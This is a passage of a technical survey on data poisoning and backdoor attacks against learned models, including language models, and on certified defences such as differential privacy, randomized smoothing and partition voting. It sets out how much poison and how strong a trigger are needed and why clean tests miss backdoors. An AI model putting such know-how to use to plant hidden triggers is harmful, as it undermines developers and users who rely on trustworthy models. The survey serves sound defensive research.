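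No such learner exists for linear separators in two or more dimensions. In the three-dimensional version of the proof, the honest examples lie on a circle on the surface of a sphere, at the edge of the positive region. The adversary adds correctly labeled negative examples on a second circle of the same size, which touches the first only at the target. The data would look the same if the second circle were the honest one and the adversary had added the first, but the target would then be negative. The learner can therefore only guess the target's label, however much honest data it has.

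This proof needs examples exactly on the boundary. If all the honest data lie at least some minimum distance from it, linear separators can be learned despite the attack, but the number of examples required can grow exponentially with the number of features. Even one added example can make a support vector machine misclassify the target, because the adversary can place a correctly labelled negative example closer to the target than any honest positive one. The theorem of Blum and colleagues implies that, on the worst distribution with 2,000 features, a support vector machine needs almost 800,000 examples to keep the expected share of vulnerable test inputs at 1%.

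If the adversary can only add up to k correctly labeled examples, a majority vote can achieve a targeted error of ε for any class with finite VC dimension d, using on the order of dk/ε training examples, up to logarithmic factors. With n training examples and η = k/n, the error is therefore of order dη, the same rate as when the adversary can replace examples and choose any labels. For some classes no learner can do better, so checking that every label is correct does not improve the worst-case rate.

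### Certifying that a prediction is correct

Even if targeted error is low, a user does not know which predictions to trust. Most certificates, including those from voting, do not solve this problem, because wrong predictions can also be certified.

*Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2022) presents learners that certify their predictions as correct. For each test input, the learner outputs a label and a robustness level, which is a share of the training data. The label is guaranteed to be correct if the true rule belongs to the class of rules the learner considers and the adversary has corrupted no more than that share. A negative level means there is no guarantee.

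To certify a label at level η, the learner considers every rule that disagrees with at most a share η of the training data. The true rule is among these because it disagrees only with corrupted examples. If all these rules give the test input the same label, that label is correct. The learner can check this without listing the rules by adding many copies of the test input with one label, finding the rule with the fewest errors, and repeating with the other label.

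For a given honest sample, the certified region at level η is the set of inputs that receive a guarantee of at least η whatever an adversary with budget η does. The adversary cannot make a guaranteed prediction wrong, but it can make the learner withhold a guarantee. If another rule differs from the true one on a share 2η of the honest examples, the adversary can relabel half of these. Each rule then conflicts with a share η of the data, so the learner cannot rule out either. The certified region therefore contains the inputs on which all rules within 2η of the true one agree. Balcan and colleagues proved matching upper and lower bounds, so no robustly-reliable learner can guarantee a larger region.

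Suppose each spam rule uses a single cutoff for the number of links, and one of these rules fits the honest mail perfectly. With 2% poison, the learner cannot exclude cutoffs that misclassify up to 4% of the honest mail in either direction. If link counts vary enough, about 8% of the mail gets no guarantee. But if the rules can treat every sender separately, no sender with less than 4% of the mail gets a guarantee. The supplier sends only 0.2%, so the filter would not certify its decision about the supplier's mail, though it might still send that mail to the spam folder.

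For linear separators, Balcan and colleagues give a polynomial-time method that works when the clean inputs follow a log-concave distribution. It covers targeted attacks under malicious noise, where the adversary cannot choose which examples to replace. The method first finds an accurate separator with an algorithm that Awasthi, Balcan and Long designed to keep average error low. It then uses the geometry of the distribution to approximate the region where all low-error separators agree. This region is nearly as large as any learner could achieve, even with unlimited computing time.

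The region can still be small when there are many features. For example, if inputs follow a standard normal distribution in p dimensions and separators pass through its centre, a separator within 2η of the true one can be tilted by an angle of up to 2πη. Most inputs lie about √p from the centre, where this tilt moves the boundary by about 2πη√p. For η = 0.001, about 5% of inputs are too close to the boundary to certify when p = 100, and about 47% when p = 10,000.

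Gao and colleagues found a similar dependence for inputs distributed uniformly over a sphere. In that setting, learners that output a linear separator can withstand targeted poisoning only if the number of poisoned examples grows more slowly than n/√p.

Certifying that poisoning did not change a prediction requires a limit on the amount of poison, but not a perfect rule. Certifying that the prediction is correct requires both, and a user cannot confirm either from data that may be poisoned. The efficient method for linear separators also requires the assumption about the distribution. For agnostic problems such as spam filtering, where the class may contain no perfect rule, Balcan and colleagues offer a weaker guarantee: a certified prediction can be wrong only if every low-error rule in the class is also wrong on that input.

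## Errors that appear only when a trigger is present

A test on honest mail cannot expose a backdoor whose trigger never appears there, and is unlikely to expose one whose trigger is very rare. Suppose the trigger is the phrase "violet harbour invoice", which appears in one honest message in a billion. A backdoor that affects only messages with this phrase can raise the clean error rate by at most one in a billion, and a test on a million fresh messages has about a 0.1% chance of including any message that contains it.

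Training error does not reveal the backdoor either. Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, point out that a backdoored model has low training error because it fits both the poisoned and the honest examples. They ask which learners can do this.

### Excess capacity

Manoj and Blum study the realizable case, with two labels and a learner that minimizes training error. In their framework, a trigger changes the input but not its true label, so a spam message is still spam after the adversary adds a phrase. The adversary succeeds if some rule in the hypothesis class fits all the training data, clean and poisoned, and the learner's rule gives most triggered inputs the adversary's label.

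According to *A Geometric Approach to Problems in Optimization and Data Science* (2025), whether a backdoor is possible depends on the excess capacity of the class of rules, also called its memorization capacity. This is the largest number k of separate sets of inputs that the class can label freely without affecting clean data. More exactly, for each of the 2^k ways to label the sets, some rule in the class must give those labels and still agree with the true rule on clean data with probability 1. A backdoor exists exactly when the capacity for sets of triggered inputs is at least one. With a capacity of k, an adversary can plant k backdoors with different triggers at once.

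Linear separators have excess capacity when the clean data have no component in some direction. For example, if no message in the clean data contains the trigger phrase, a linear spam filter can give the phrase any weight without changing how it classifies those messages. A large enough weight toward "legitimate" then lets through any spam message that contains the phrase.

The same class has no excess capacity if clean data can appear anywhere in the input space, because any two separators then disagree about some clean inputs. Other classes can lack excess capacity even when some inputs never appear in clean data. One example is the class of rules "spam if the message has more than t links", when the right cutoff is 10 and clean mail contains every number of links from 0 to 50. No clean message has 60 links, but a rule that accepts a message with 60 must have a cutoff of at least 60, so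 it also accepts all the ordinary spam with 11 to 50. Excess capacity therefore depends on both the class and the data, unlike the VC dimension, which depends only on the class.

For linear separators with an unused direction, on the order of (d + log(1/δ))/ε poisoned examples are enough, where d is the VC dimension, ε is the share of triggered inputs on which the backdoor may fail, and δ is the probability that the whole attack fails. This number does not depend on the size of the training set, so the poisoned share can shrink toward zero as the clean data grow. The number can still be large because the proof has to cover every rule that fits the training data. For 1,000 word features and ε = 10%, it is about 10,000 messages, ignoring constants.

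A learner can detect some poisoning if it knows how wide a margin separates the clean classes, and if the trigger moves inputs by no more than that margin. Manoj and Blum prove that, with enough poison in the data, no linear separator can keep the full margin on every training example, so failure to find one is a sign of poisoning. They also prove that, under certain assumptions, learning a model without the backdoor is nearly equivalent to identifying the poisoned examples.

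Zero excess capacity rules out only backdoors that fit the poisoned data perfectly without reducing clean accuracy. If clean data follow a normal distribution, every input is possible, so linear separators have no excess capacity. A strong enough trigger can still make them misclassify most triggered inputs while slightly reducing clean accuracy.

### Poison share, trigger and clean data

Wang, Kundu and colleagues (2023), in *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective*, bounded the errors on both kinds of input. In their model, each training example has a probability η of becoming poisoned, in which case the adversary shifts the input by a fixed vector, the trigger, and assigns the target label. The learner estimates the probability of each label, and its risk is the average gap between its estimate and the correct probability. For a trigger at right angles to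 the line between the class means, the bounds are

clean risk ≤ (r + b)/(1−η),

triggered risk ≤ (r + b)/η.

Here r is the model's risk on fresh data from the poisoned mixture, and b measures how much clean and triggered data overlap. Specifically, b is the probability that a clean input lies at least a quarter of the trigger's length from its class mean, measured in the trigger's direction, for the class where that probability is larger.

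At η = 2%, the bound multiplies r + b by 1.02 for clean inputs and by 50 for triggered ones. Suppose r is 0.1% and the clean data are normally distributed. A trigger 16 standard deviations long makes b about 0.006%, so the triggered risk is at most about 5%. If the trigger is 8 standard deviations long, b is 4.6% and the bound exceeds 1, so it guarantees nothing.

Wang and colleagues also proved lower bounds that depend on the poison share, the trigger and the clean distribution. For a given trigger length, both risks are lowest when the trigger points in the direction where the clean density falls fastest. For normally distributed data, this is the direction with the least variance. With such data and a fixed poison share, the trigger's length must grow at least as fast as √(ln n) for both risks to shrink as fast as a clean model's risk. If the clean data do not vary in some direction, a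 trigger of any length in that direction is enough. This can explain why triggers too faint for people to notice sometimes work.

In an experiment on CIFAR-10 images, increasing the brightness of a small trigger patch from 15 to 30 (out of 255) raised the share of triggered images that received the target label from 87% to 99%.

The upper bound is much weaker when the poison share η is tiny, because it includes the factor 1/η. With 20 poisoned messages among a million, that factor is 50,000. Wang and colleagues left open the question of when a backdoor can succeed as its share of the data goes to zero.

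### One poisoned example

Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025) proved in *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* that a single poisoned example can be enough to create a backdoor. Their adversary never sees the clean examples but knows how many there are, the maximum length R of a clean input, a bound on the model's output and the details of training.

A poisoned example can offset its small share of the training data by having a long input vector. In a linear classifier, each clean example pulls the parameters along the poisoned example's direction in proportion to its component in that direction. If no component exceeds τR, where R is the length of the longest clean input, the n clean examples together pull with a strength of at most nτR, and a poisoned example longer than about nτR outweighs them. A random direction in a space with many features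 is nearly perpendicular to every clean input, so τ is small. With 10,000 features and 1,000 clean examples, τ is below 0.04 with probability about 94%. The poisoned example then has to be about 40 times as long as the longest clean one, and the required length grows with n.

The theorem is stronger if the adversary knows a direction along which the clean data have zero mean and zero variance. The required length then no longer depends on n. The fitted parameters split into two perpendicular parts, one determined by the clean data and the other by the poison. The poisoned linear model therefore makes exactly the same predictions on clean data as a model trained without the poison, so testing on clean data cannot reveal the poisoning. If the mean or variance along the direction is nonzero, Peinemann and colleagues prove only an upper bound on clean risk.

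The result for neural networks covers ReLU networks, whose units output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs on unchanged. The networks must have no bias terms, the constants that a unit normally adds to its input. Without them, doubling the input doubles the output, so a large enough trigger outweighs the rest of the input. The proof also requires very wide layers whose weights stay close to their random starting values, and many practical networks do not meet this condition.

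In experiments on classification tasks, including spam detection, one poisoned example was enough to make the models give every triggered test input the adversary's label. On some datasets, that example was no longer than the longest clean one, far shorter than the proof requires. Clean accuracy fell modestly in some cases. Peinemann and colleagues did not study how to detect poisoned examples, and a simple check of input lengths would catch one 40 times longer than the rest.

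### How strong the trigger must be

Most adversaries can't use such extreme examples or count on a completely unused direction. In *Why Backdooring Neural Networks Is So Easy?*, Seddik and Seddik (2026) calculated how strong a trigger such an adversary needs at each poison share, a relationship they call the budget curve.

The clean data come from two classes, both normally distributed with the same covariance and with means on opposite sides of the origin. The adversary adds the trigger to some inputs from one class and gives them the other class's label. Because the classes are equally common, poison that makes up a share η of the whole dataset makes up 2η of the class it comes from.

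Let S be the distance of each class mean from the origin and a the length of the trigger, both measured in standard deviations of the data within a class. The best clean classifier has accuracy Φ(S), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. For S = 1.5, the accuracy is 93%. The trigger is perpendicular to the line between the class means in these units, so adding it does not change the clean classifier's predictions.

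The model is a single quadratic neuron,

f(x) = wᵀx + (β/2)(uᵀx)² + c,

whose sign gives the predicted class. Least squares fits w, β and c to the labels +1 and −1, with unlimited data. The vector u is the direction of the neuron's feature. Setting β to zero leaves a linear classifier, which stands for a network whose features stay frozen during training. To represent a network that learns its features, Seddik and Seddik point u in the direction that responds most strongly to the trigger. While the effect of the poison is still small, it works as follows:

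1. With frozen features, poisoned inputs lie a distance a out along the trigger, and least squares gives that direction a weight proportional to ηa. A triggered test input is also displaced by a, so the model's output changes in proportion to ηa × a = ηa².

2. With learned features, the squared feature has a value of about a² on poisoned inputs, and least squares gives it a weight β proportional to ηa². The trigger produces a value of about a² again at test time, so the output changes in proportion to ηa² × a² = ηa⁴.

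Both effects level off when the trigger is very strong. For small poison shares, the attack success rate approaches

frozen features: Φ(−S + [(1+2S²)/S] × ηa²/(1+ηa²)),

learned features: Φ(−S + [(1+2S²)/S] × ηa⁴/(2+ηa⁴)).

To keep the success rate constant as η shrinks, the adversary must keep ηa² constant with frozen features and ηa⁴ constant with learned ones. The trigger strength a therefore grows as η^(−1/2) with frozen features and as η^(−1/4) with learned ones. The table gives the strength needed for a 90% success rate when S = 1.5, according to these formulas.

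| Poison share η | Frozen features | Learned features |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 177 standard deviations | 16 |
| 0.0001% | 1,770 | 50 |

Cutting the poison a hundredfold thus requires a trigger 10 times as strong with frozen features, but only about 3.2 times as strong with learned features. An estimate based on a linear model would therefore overstate the trigger strength an adversary needs, and the error grows as the poison gets rarer. Feature learning does not raise the maximum success rate, which is 98.5% in both cases for S = 1.5.

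For a fixed trigger, clean accuracy changes only in proportion to η², as clean loss does near its minimum. The poison shifts the model's output by an amount of order η. This lowers accuracy on the class from which the adversary took its examples and raises it on the other by the same amount, so the average hardly changes. Measuring each class separately would reveal the order-η change, but a small η would require a very large test set.

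### What the neuron leaves out

Real networks have many neurons, limited data, and learned features. Seddik and Seddik tested the effect of learned features by training u along with everything else, with 5% poison. The learned direction reached 95% of the maximum possible alignment with the trigger at a = 4 and 64% at a = 16. The quadratic effect dominates once the alignment exceeds roughly (2η)^(1/4) of its maximum, or 12% at η = 0.01%, so partial alignment is enough. A random frozen direction in 10,000 dimensions typically has an alignment of about 1%.

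The experiments with images support the theory only indirectly. Seddik and Seddik measured the means and covariances of two classes from each of three image datasets, then drew 10,000 training points from normal distributions with those values. The fitted exponents were close to −1/4 and −1/2 for poison shares between 0.5% and 18% of the whole dataset. This confirms that the formulas hold with limited data, but only for normally distributed points. In a separate experiment, they trained a neural network with either nearly frozen or learned features. At every poison share they tried, a weaker trigger was enough when the network learned features. This supports the direction of the effect in networks, but not the exact exponents.

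Seddik and Seddik's formula implies that a smaller trigger is enough in a direction where the clean data vary less, because a trigger of fixed size covers more standard deviations there. This agrees with what Wang and colleagues found, although Seddik and Seddik write the opposite. As the variance goes to zero, as in an unused direction, so does the required size.

They suggest that their result may explain the finding that backdoors in language models need a nearly constant number of poisoned documents. The quarter-power law explains this only partly, because if the poison count stays fixed while the dataset grows 16-fold, the poisoned share falls 16-fold and the trigger must become twice as strong. Excess capacity fits the finding more closely when the trigger is a phrase that clean text never contains, because the sufficient poison count then does not depend on the amount of clean data.

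### When a stronger training trigger weakens the backdoor

In Seddik and Seddik's model, the trigger has the same strength in training and at test time. *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues, 2026) instead fixes the trigger's strength at test time and varies it only in the training data. This fits cases where the trigger's strength is limited in use, for example when a sticker on a road sign can only be so large.

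They study linear classifiers with regularization, a penalty on large weights, and normally distributed classes. The number of features grows in proportion to the number of examples. For squared loss and a trigger unrelated to the difference between the classes, the average weight that the model gives to the trigger direction is approximately

h(s) = As/(B + Cs²),

where s is the strength of the training trigger and A, B and C do not depend on s. The weight rises at first, peaks at s = √(B/C) and then falls toward zero. A very strong trigger puts the poisoned examples so far out that even a small weight classifies them correctly, and the model has no reason to learn a larger one. That small weight is then not enough for the weaker trigger at test time. Because C is proportional to the poison share, the peak moves outward roughly as η^(−1/2) when η is small.

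The same formula applies when the two triggers are equally strong. The effect on the output is then s × h(s) = As²/(B + Cs²), which keeps rising with s but levels off, as in Seddik and Seddik's result for frozen features.

| Training trigger, relative to the peak strength | Effect of a fixed test trigger, relative to its maximum | Effect of an equally strong test trigger, relative to its limit |
|---|---|---|
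| half | 80% | 20% |
| equal | 100% | 50% |
| twice | 80% | 80% |
| ten times | 20% | 99% |

The two theories are therefore compatible. The budget curve applies when the adversary can use the same trigger in training and at test time, and the peak appears when the test trigger is limited. Flynn and colleagues proved that the weight also peaks for other common losses, including logistic loss, but their theory does not cover feature learning.

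They found that clean accuracy also rises with the strength of the training trigger. As the poisoned examples move away from the clean ones, they interfere less with the boundary between the clean classes, and the model gives more weight to the real difference between those classes. This larger weight improves accuracy only because limited data add noise to the other weights, and a stronger real signal helps outweigh that noise. With unlimited data, the benefit disappears. In their calculation for two classes of CIFAR-10, with about one feature for every three examples, the noise accounts for about 20% of the variance of the model's output.

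Logistic regression on the real images closely followed the predictions. A ResNet-18, a deep network for images, showed the same patterns when 5% of its training data was poisoned. Clean accuracy rose with the training trigger's strength, while attack success rose and then fell. The attack also worked best in directions where the images vary little. These results don't provide a defence, since an adversary can choose a trigger of moderate strength.

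### Reconstructing a backdoor from examples

A defender who suspects a backdoor may want to know exactly which inputs activate it. A single trigger phrase is easy to block once found. But some backdoors respond to a more general pattern, such as a writing style. The defender then needs to identify the pattern itself, because the adversary can keep producing new inputs that fit it, and blocking them one at a time does not help.

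Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, asked whether an adversary could hide this rule the way cryptography hides a secret key, so that only the adversary could recognize triggers. The answer is no if the rule affects training only through the labels of the poisoned data. In that case, training the backdoored model amounts to learning the rule from labelled examples. A defender with equally many examples, labelled as triggers or non-triggers, can run the same training procedure and get a model that recognizes triggers about as accurately. This leads to a dichotomy:

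- If an efficient learner can learn the rule, a defender can reconstruct it with no more labelled examples than the adversary used.
- If no efficient learner can learn the rule, no efficient training procedure can install it through poisoned labels.

A secret key does not change this. If the key is part of the model's input, a defender with full access can read it. If not, the key affects the weights only through the labels, and the same argument applies.

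Kaneko tested the dichotomy on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. Under the easy rule, a list is a trigger if the number in one secret position is at least 512. Under the hard rule, a list is a trigger if the sum of its numbers, each multiplied by a secret weight, leaves a remainder of at least 512 when divided by 1,024. The defender fine-tuned the same base model as the adversary, on the same number of examples, to answer whether an input was a trigger. The table shows the results with 10,000 triggered training examples, where guessing gives 50%.

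| Rule | Backdoored model's accuracy on new inputs | Defender's accuracy on new inputs |
|---|---|---|
| easy | 86–94% | 85–93% |
| hard | 50–51% | 48–51% |

With the hard rule, the backdoored models still separated triggers from non-triggers in their own training data with 82% to 87% accuracy. They had memorized many of the examples without learning a rule that worked on new ones. Kaneko also tried three published types of backdoor, based on sentence structure, writing style and word statistics. The backdoored models averaged between 79% and 90% accuracy on these. The defender averaged 80% on writing style and between 84% and 88% on the other two.

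The argument relies on the defender already having representative examples of triggers, which clean data do not provide. To test how hard these are to get, Kaneko used backdoors that respond only when the input contains every string in a set of one to ten. Kaneko generated likely triggers with an existing search method and labelled them using the backdoored model's own responses. With one or two strings, the defender needed no more examples than with perfect labels, and with three to eight it needed about three times as many. With ten, most runs failed to reach 95% accuracy even with 10,000 examples.

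The theorem also does not cover adversaries who edit the weights directly, tamper with the randomness used in training, or optimize the poisoned inputs to carry information about a secret key. Researchers have built cryptographically protected backdoors by changing weights or training randomness, but an adversary who controls only the labels cannot do so.

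## Bounds from training procedures that depend little on any few examples

If no small group of training examples can change a model much, no small group of poisoned examples can either. Two ways to make this precise are uniform stability, which limits how much one example can change the loss, and differential privacy, which limits how much one example can change the probability of any outcome of training.

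### Uniform stability

A learner is β-uniformly stable if replacing any one training example changes its expected loss on any test input by at most β. Replacing k examples one at a time therefore changes the expected loss by at most kβ. This bound is the same for every test input, so it holds even if the adversary chooses a target input before poisoning the data.

Gradient descent is uniformly stable if the loss is smooth, no example's gradient is longer than C, and the loss curves upward by at least μ in every direction. Then β is at most 2C²/(μn), and replacing a share η of the data raises the expected loss on any input by at most 2C²η/μ.

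Developers usually get the curvature μ by adding a penalty on large weights, but this penalty also makes the model learn less from rare examples. In the spam filter example, 20 poisoned messages and two honest ones gave the supplier's address a spam score of 0.91. With a penalty of μ = 1, the score falls to 0.02. But a genuine spammer with 22 messages in the training data would also get a score of 0.02.

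### Differential privacy

Differential privacy was designed to stop people from working out whether someone's data were used in training. A randomized learner is ε-differentially private if, for every dataset and every set of possible models, no change to a single example multiplies the probability that the trained model is in that set by more than e^ε.

A learner can be stable without being private. Suppose a learner reports the fraction of training messages labelled spam. Relabelling one message out of 1,000 might change the output from 0.300 to 0.301, which barely affects the loss. But the probability that the output is exactly 0.301 rises from 0 to 1, and under ε-differential privacy a probability can grow by at most a factor of e^ε, so it can't rise from 0. A private learner would have to add random noise to the fraction. Privacy does imply some stability. If the loss lies between 0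 and 1, changing one training example changes the expected loss by at most 1−e^(−ε), or 9.5 percentage points at ε = 0.1.

### What group privacy guarantees

The guarantee for one example extends to groups:

1. Changing k examples one at a time multiplies the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε each time, so by at most e^(kε) in total.
2. This applies to the outcome "the loss exceeds a", for every threshold a.
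3. The expected value of a loss between 0 and 1 is the integral of these probabilities over a from 0 to 1, so it also grows by a factor of at most e^(kε).

The table shows the highest expected error this allows if the error without poison is 3%.

| Privacy parameter | 1 change | 10 changes | 50 changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 0.01 | 3.03% | 3.3% | 4.9% |
| ε = 0.1 | 3.3% | 8.2% | no useful limit |
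| ε = 1 | 8.2% | no useful limit | no useful limit |

At ε = 0.1, 50 changes multiply the limit on error by 148, which takes it far above 100%. Applying the same argument to accuracy guarantees only that the model is right at least 0.65% of the time. The table also makes small values of ε look better than they are, because they usually require more noise, which raises the error of the unpoisoned model.

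The factor e^(kε) applies to each test input separately, so it limits targeted error as well as average error, including error on inputs that contain a trigger. If a filter trained without poison would let through 3% of spam containing the trigger phrase, 10 poisoned messages can raise this to at most 8.2%. The bound is a multiple of the error rate without poison, so it is weak for inputs that the clean model often gets wrong.

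Privacy also limits what the filter can learn from honest data. At ε = 0.1, the supplier's two honest messages can together multiply the probability of any outcome by at most 1.22.

Ma, Zhu and Hsu introduced this bound as a defence against poisoning in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners* (2019). They also proved a version for (ε, δ)-differential privacy, a weaker definition that lets each probability exceed the e^ε limit by a small amount δ. For ε = 0.1, δ = 0.00001 and 10 changes, this allowance adds only 0.016 percentage points to the maximum error.

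The protection that differential privacy gives against poisoning was tested by attacking private versions of logistic and ridge regression. In one task with 317 training points and ε = 0.1, the attack raised the expected loss on a chosen set of inputs to 0.60 by moving 10 points and to 1.79 by moving all of them. The attacks did less damage than the bound allows. Either they were not the strongest possible, or the bound is loose because it assumes only that the learner is private.

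### The exponential mechanism

For a fixed ε, the bound depends on the number of changed examples, not their share of the dataset. At ε = 0.1 and a clean error of 3%, the bound stops being useful after about 35 changes, which is 3.5% of 1,000 messages but 0.0035% of a million. To withstand the same share of poisoned examples as the dataset grows, a learner has to depend less on each example.

The exponential mechanism, which Chornomaz and colleagues used to reach the √(dη) rate for targeted error, is a training procedure that depends little on any few examples. It picks each rule with probability proportional to e^(−tL), where L is the rule's training error. Empirical risk minimization, by contrast, can depend heavily on a few examples. Suppose rule A misclassifies 10.0% of the training data and rule B misclassifies 10.1%. Empirical risk minimization always picks A. An adversary who relabels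 0.1% of the data can swap the two error rates, so that the learner always picks B. If A and B disagree on the target, the learner's prediction there flips.

With t = 68, if A and B are the only rules, the probability that the exponential mechanism picks A falls only from 51.7% to 48.3%. The mechanism still rarely picks bad rules, since one with an error of 20% would be about 900 times less likely to be picked than A.

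In general, this change is at most a factor of e^(2tη) for a poison share η. The same limit holds for the total probability of all the rules that misclassify a given input, whichever input the adversary chose.

Each example is 1/n of the data, so the mechanism is differentially private with ε = 2t/n. With a million examples and t = 68, changing 1,000 of them multiplies the probability of any outcome by at most 1.15. However, picking a rule at random raises the expected training error by at most (ln N)/t, where N is the number of rules. For 100 rules and t = 68, this is 6.8 percentage points. The learner also has to compute a weight for every rule, which is impractical when there are many.

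### Adding noise to the training data

Randomized smoothing gets stability by adding noise to the data and letting the resulting models vote. Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing*, applied it to training labels. Each training label is flipped with probability q before a model is trained, and the final prediction is the one that is most likely over all the possible noise. If the winning label has a share p of the vote, an adversary cannot change the winner by flipping r labels as long as

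r ≤ ln[1/(4p(1−p))] / (2(1−2q) ln[(1−q)/q]).

For q = 40% and p = 99%, this certifies the prediction against 19 flips, while group privacy would certify it against only nine. One flipped label multiplies any probability by at most 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, so the losing label's 1% share could pass 50% after ten flips. This bound is too pessimistic because the factor reaches 1.5 for all ten labels only if the noise comes out the same way for all of them. Rosenfeld and colleagues found that a slower, exact calculation certifies about twice as many flips as their formula.

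More noise increases the number of certified flips for a given vote, but it also makes the vote closer. On harder datasets, Rosenfeld and colleagues therefore used very little noise and relied on overwhelming majorities. At q = 0.01%, certifying 23 flips with the formula requires the losing label's share to be below 10⁻¹⁸⁴. Nobody could train enough models to verify such a small share by counting votes, so Rosenfeld and colleagues used a least-squares classifier. Its output is a weighted sum of the training labels, which let them bound the vote mathematically without sampling.

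On the Dogfish photographs, with 1,800 training labels, this classifier was correct and certified against 23 label flips on 81.3% of test images. A simple attack on an undefended model could change the prediction on more than 99% of test images with at most 23 flips. The guarantee covers only changes to the labels. The image features came from a network trained on other photographs, which the adversary could not change.

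Backdoor attacks change the test input as well as the training data. *On Certifying Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) added noise to both. It showed on part of MNIST that this could certify robustness against backdoors, but that existing smoothing methods had limited effectiveness.

Weber, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *RAB*, added normally distributed noise to the training inputs and trained up to 1,000 models on different noisy copies. If the adversary adds the same trigger to r training inputs, the certificate holds for triggers shorter than

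(σ/(2√r)) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise, p_A and p_B are the vote shares of the two leading labels, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With σ = 0.2 and a vote of 90% to 10%, the certificate covers a trigger of length 0.25 in one training image, or of length 0.1 in six.

A test of the smoothed classifier on CIFAR-10 used a one-pixel trigger of length 0.1 and triggered images that had fooled an ordinary model. The smoothed classifier got 42.9% of these images right and could certify 24.5%. Its accuracy on clean images was 56.7%, compared with 59.9% for the ordinary model. Making the individual models differentially private did not significantly improve the certified accuracy.

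This certificate guarantees the same prediction as training on data without the trigger, but those data still contain the adversary's wrong labels. Weber and colleagues note that the classifier can therefore still be vulnerable to label flipping.

### Tighter privacy accounting

Group privacy bounds are loose partly because they describe a learner by a single ε or pair (ε, δ). A privacy profile instead gives the smallest valid δ for every ε. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) shows that this profile is enough to compute a smoothing certificate. Existing software for calculating privacy can therefore be used for certificates, even when training and testing involve different kinds of noise.

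The paper applies this to DP-SGD, the standard private version of gradient descent. At each step, DP-SGD picks a random batch, shortens any gradient that exceeds a fixed length, and adds noise to the result. The developer trains many models this way and counts how many predict each label for a test input. The profile for k changed examples then shows how far the winning label's share could fall. The calculation handles each split of the k changes into additions and removals separately, because a single profile covering all the splits would give a weaker guarantee.

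If the developer also adds noise to the test input, the two profiles combine into one certificate covering both the poisoned data and a small trigger. Unlike Weber and colleagues' certificate, this one holds when the adversary adds or removes whole training examples, including their labels.

In tests on MNIST and CIFAR-10, the new method certified more predictions than earlier privacy-based accounting. The paper also found that an earlier analysis had not accounted for several changed examples moving a training step further than one can. The method's main drawbacks are lower accuracy and the need to train many models. Sosnin and colleagues connect poisoning and privacy in the other direction, deriving privacy guarantees from limits on the parameters that training can reach.

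### Why faulty machines do more harm than poisoned data

Uniform stability also limits overfitting. If a learner is β-uniformly stable, its expected losses on fresh data and on the training data differ by at most β. Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues (2026) used this bound in *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* to compare two threats to training spread over many machines.

In this setting, each of n machines holds its own data and sends gradients to a central server, and f of the machines are compromised. A poisoned machine follows the training procedure correctly but has corrupted data, which the adversary must choose before training starts. A Byzantine machine can send any message and adapt it to what the other machines send. The server averages the n−f gradients that agree best with one another and discards the other f.

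Boudou and colleagues measured how much the model changes when one honest example changes while f of the n machines misbehave. For convex losses, machines with poisoned data add instability of order f/(n−f). Byzantine machines, which can send arbitrary updates, can add at least order √(f/(n−2f)) when they make up a third or more of the total. Ignoring constants, these rates are 0.5 and 1 when 5 of 15 machines misbehave, and about 1 and 22 when 500 of 1,001 do.

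The proof of the Byzantine bound shows where the difference comes from. Suppose 15 machines each send a single number. Five honest machines send 1, five send −1, and the five Byzantine machines send 2. The server averages the ten numbers that are closest together, the 1s and the 2s, and gets 1.5, although the honest average is 0. If one honest example changes, the Byzantine machines detect the change in the honest messages and start sending an enormous number. The server then discards their messages and the average drops to nearly 0, so the change to one example affects every later step of training.

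Poisoned machines cannot do this because their messages are real gradients, whose size the loss function limits, and their data cannot change in response to other machines. Changing an honest example can still alter which gradients the server keeps, but this replaces at most f of the n−f gradients in the average, and all of these gradients are limited in size.

Earlier work had found that Byzantine machines and data poisoning do similar harm to the loss on the honest training data, but their effects differ on fresh data. Boudou and colleagues constructed a problem in which the gap between training and test loss is proportional to the instability, so Byzantine machines provably cause a larger gap than any data poisoning can. In simulations with 15 machines, Byzantine machines also caused a larger gap than data poisoning when fewer than a third misbehaved, but whether the rates differ in that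 range is still unknown.

These results measure sensitivity to honest examples and leave out the loss on the training data, so they do not bound the total damage from poison. They do suggest that it is worth requiring machines to prove cryptographically that their gradients come from data they committed to in advance. Such proofs limit a Byzantine machine to the harm it could do by poisoning its data, but they cannot show that the data are unpoisoned.

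## Certificates from voting over disjoint parts of the data

A developer can train many models and limit how many of them one example can affect, instead of limiting how much it can change a single model. Gao et al. and Hanneke et al. used majority votes among such models to prove their bounds on targeted error. Levine and Feizi's method, Deep Partition Aggregation, uses the same idea to certify individual predictions of deep networks.

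### The vote and its certificate

The method works as follows:

1. A fixed rule assigns each training example to one of S disjoint parts, called shards, using only the content of that example. For images, Levine and Feizi add up the pixel values, divide the total by S and use the remainder as the shard number.
2. The developer trains one model on each shard.
3. For each test input, every model votes for a class, and the class with the most votes wins. Ties go to whichever class comes first in a fixed order.

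The rule must prevent poison from moving honest examples between shards. If the developer assigned examples to shards in rotation, one example inserted at the start would move every later example to a different shard and could change every model. Levine and Feizi also sort the examples in each shard and fix the random seed, so that an unchanged shard always produces the same model.

Suppose the leading class has *a* votes and another class has *b*. Adding or removing one example changes one shard, and so at most one vote. At worst, that vote moves from the leader to the other class and reduces the gap by two. After *k* such changes, the gap is at least *a* − *b* − 2*k*. If *a* − *b* is at least 2*k* + 1, the leader is still ahead by at least one vote. If this holds for the runner-up, it also holds for every class further behind.

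With 100 shards, for example, a vote of 62 to 30, with eight votes for other classes, has a gap of 32. This certifies the prediction against 15 changes, because the worst possible result is then 47 to 45. A sixteenth change could produce a tie.

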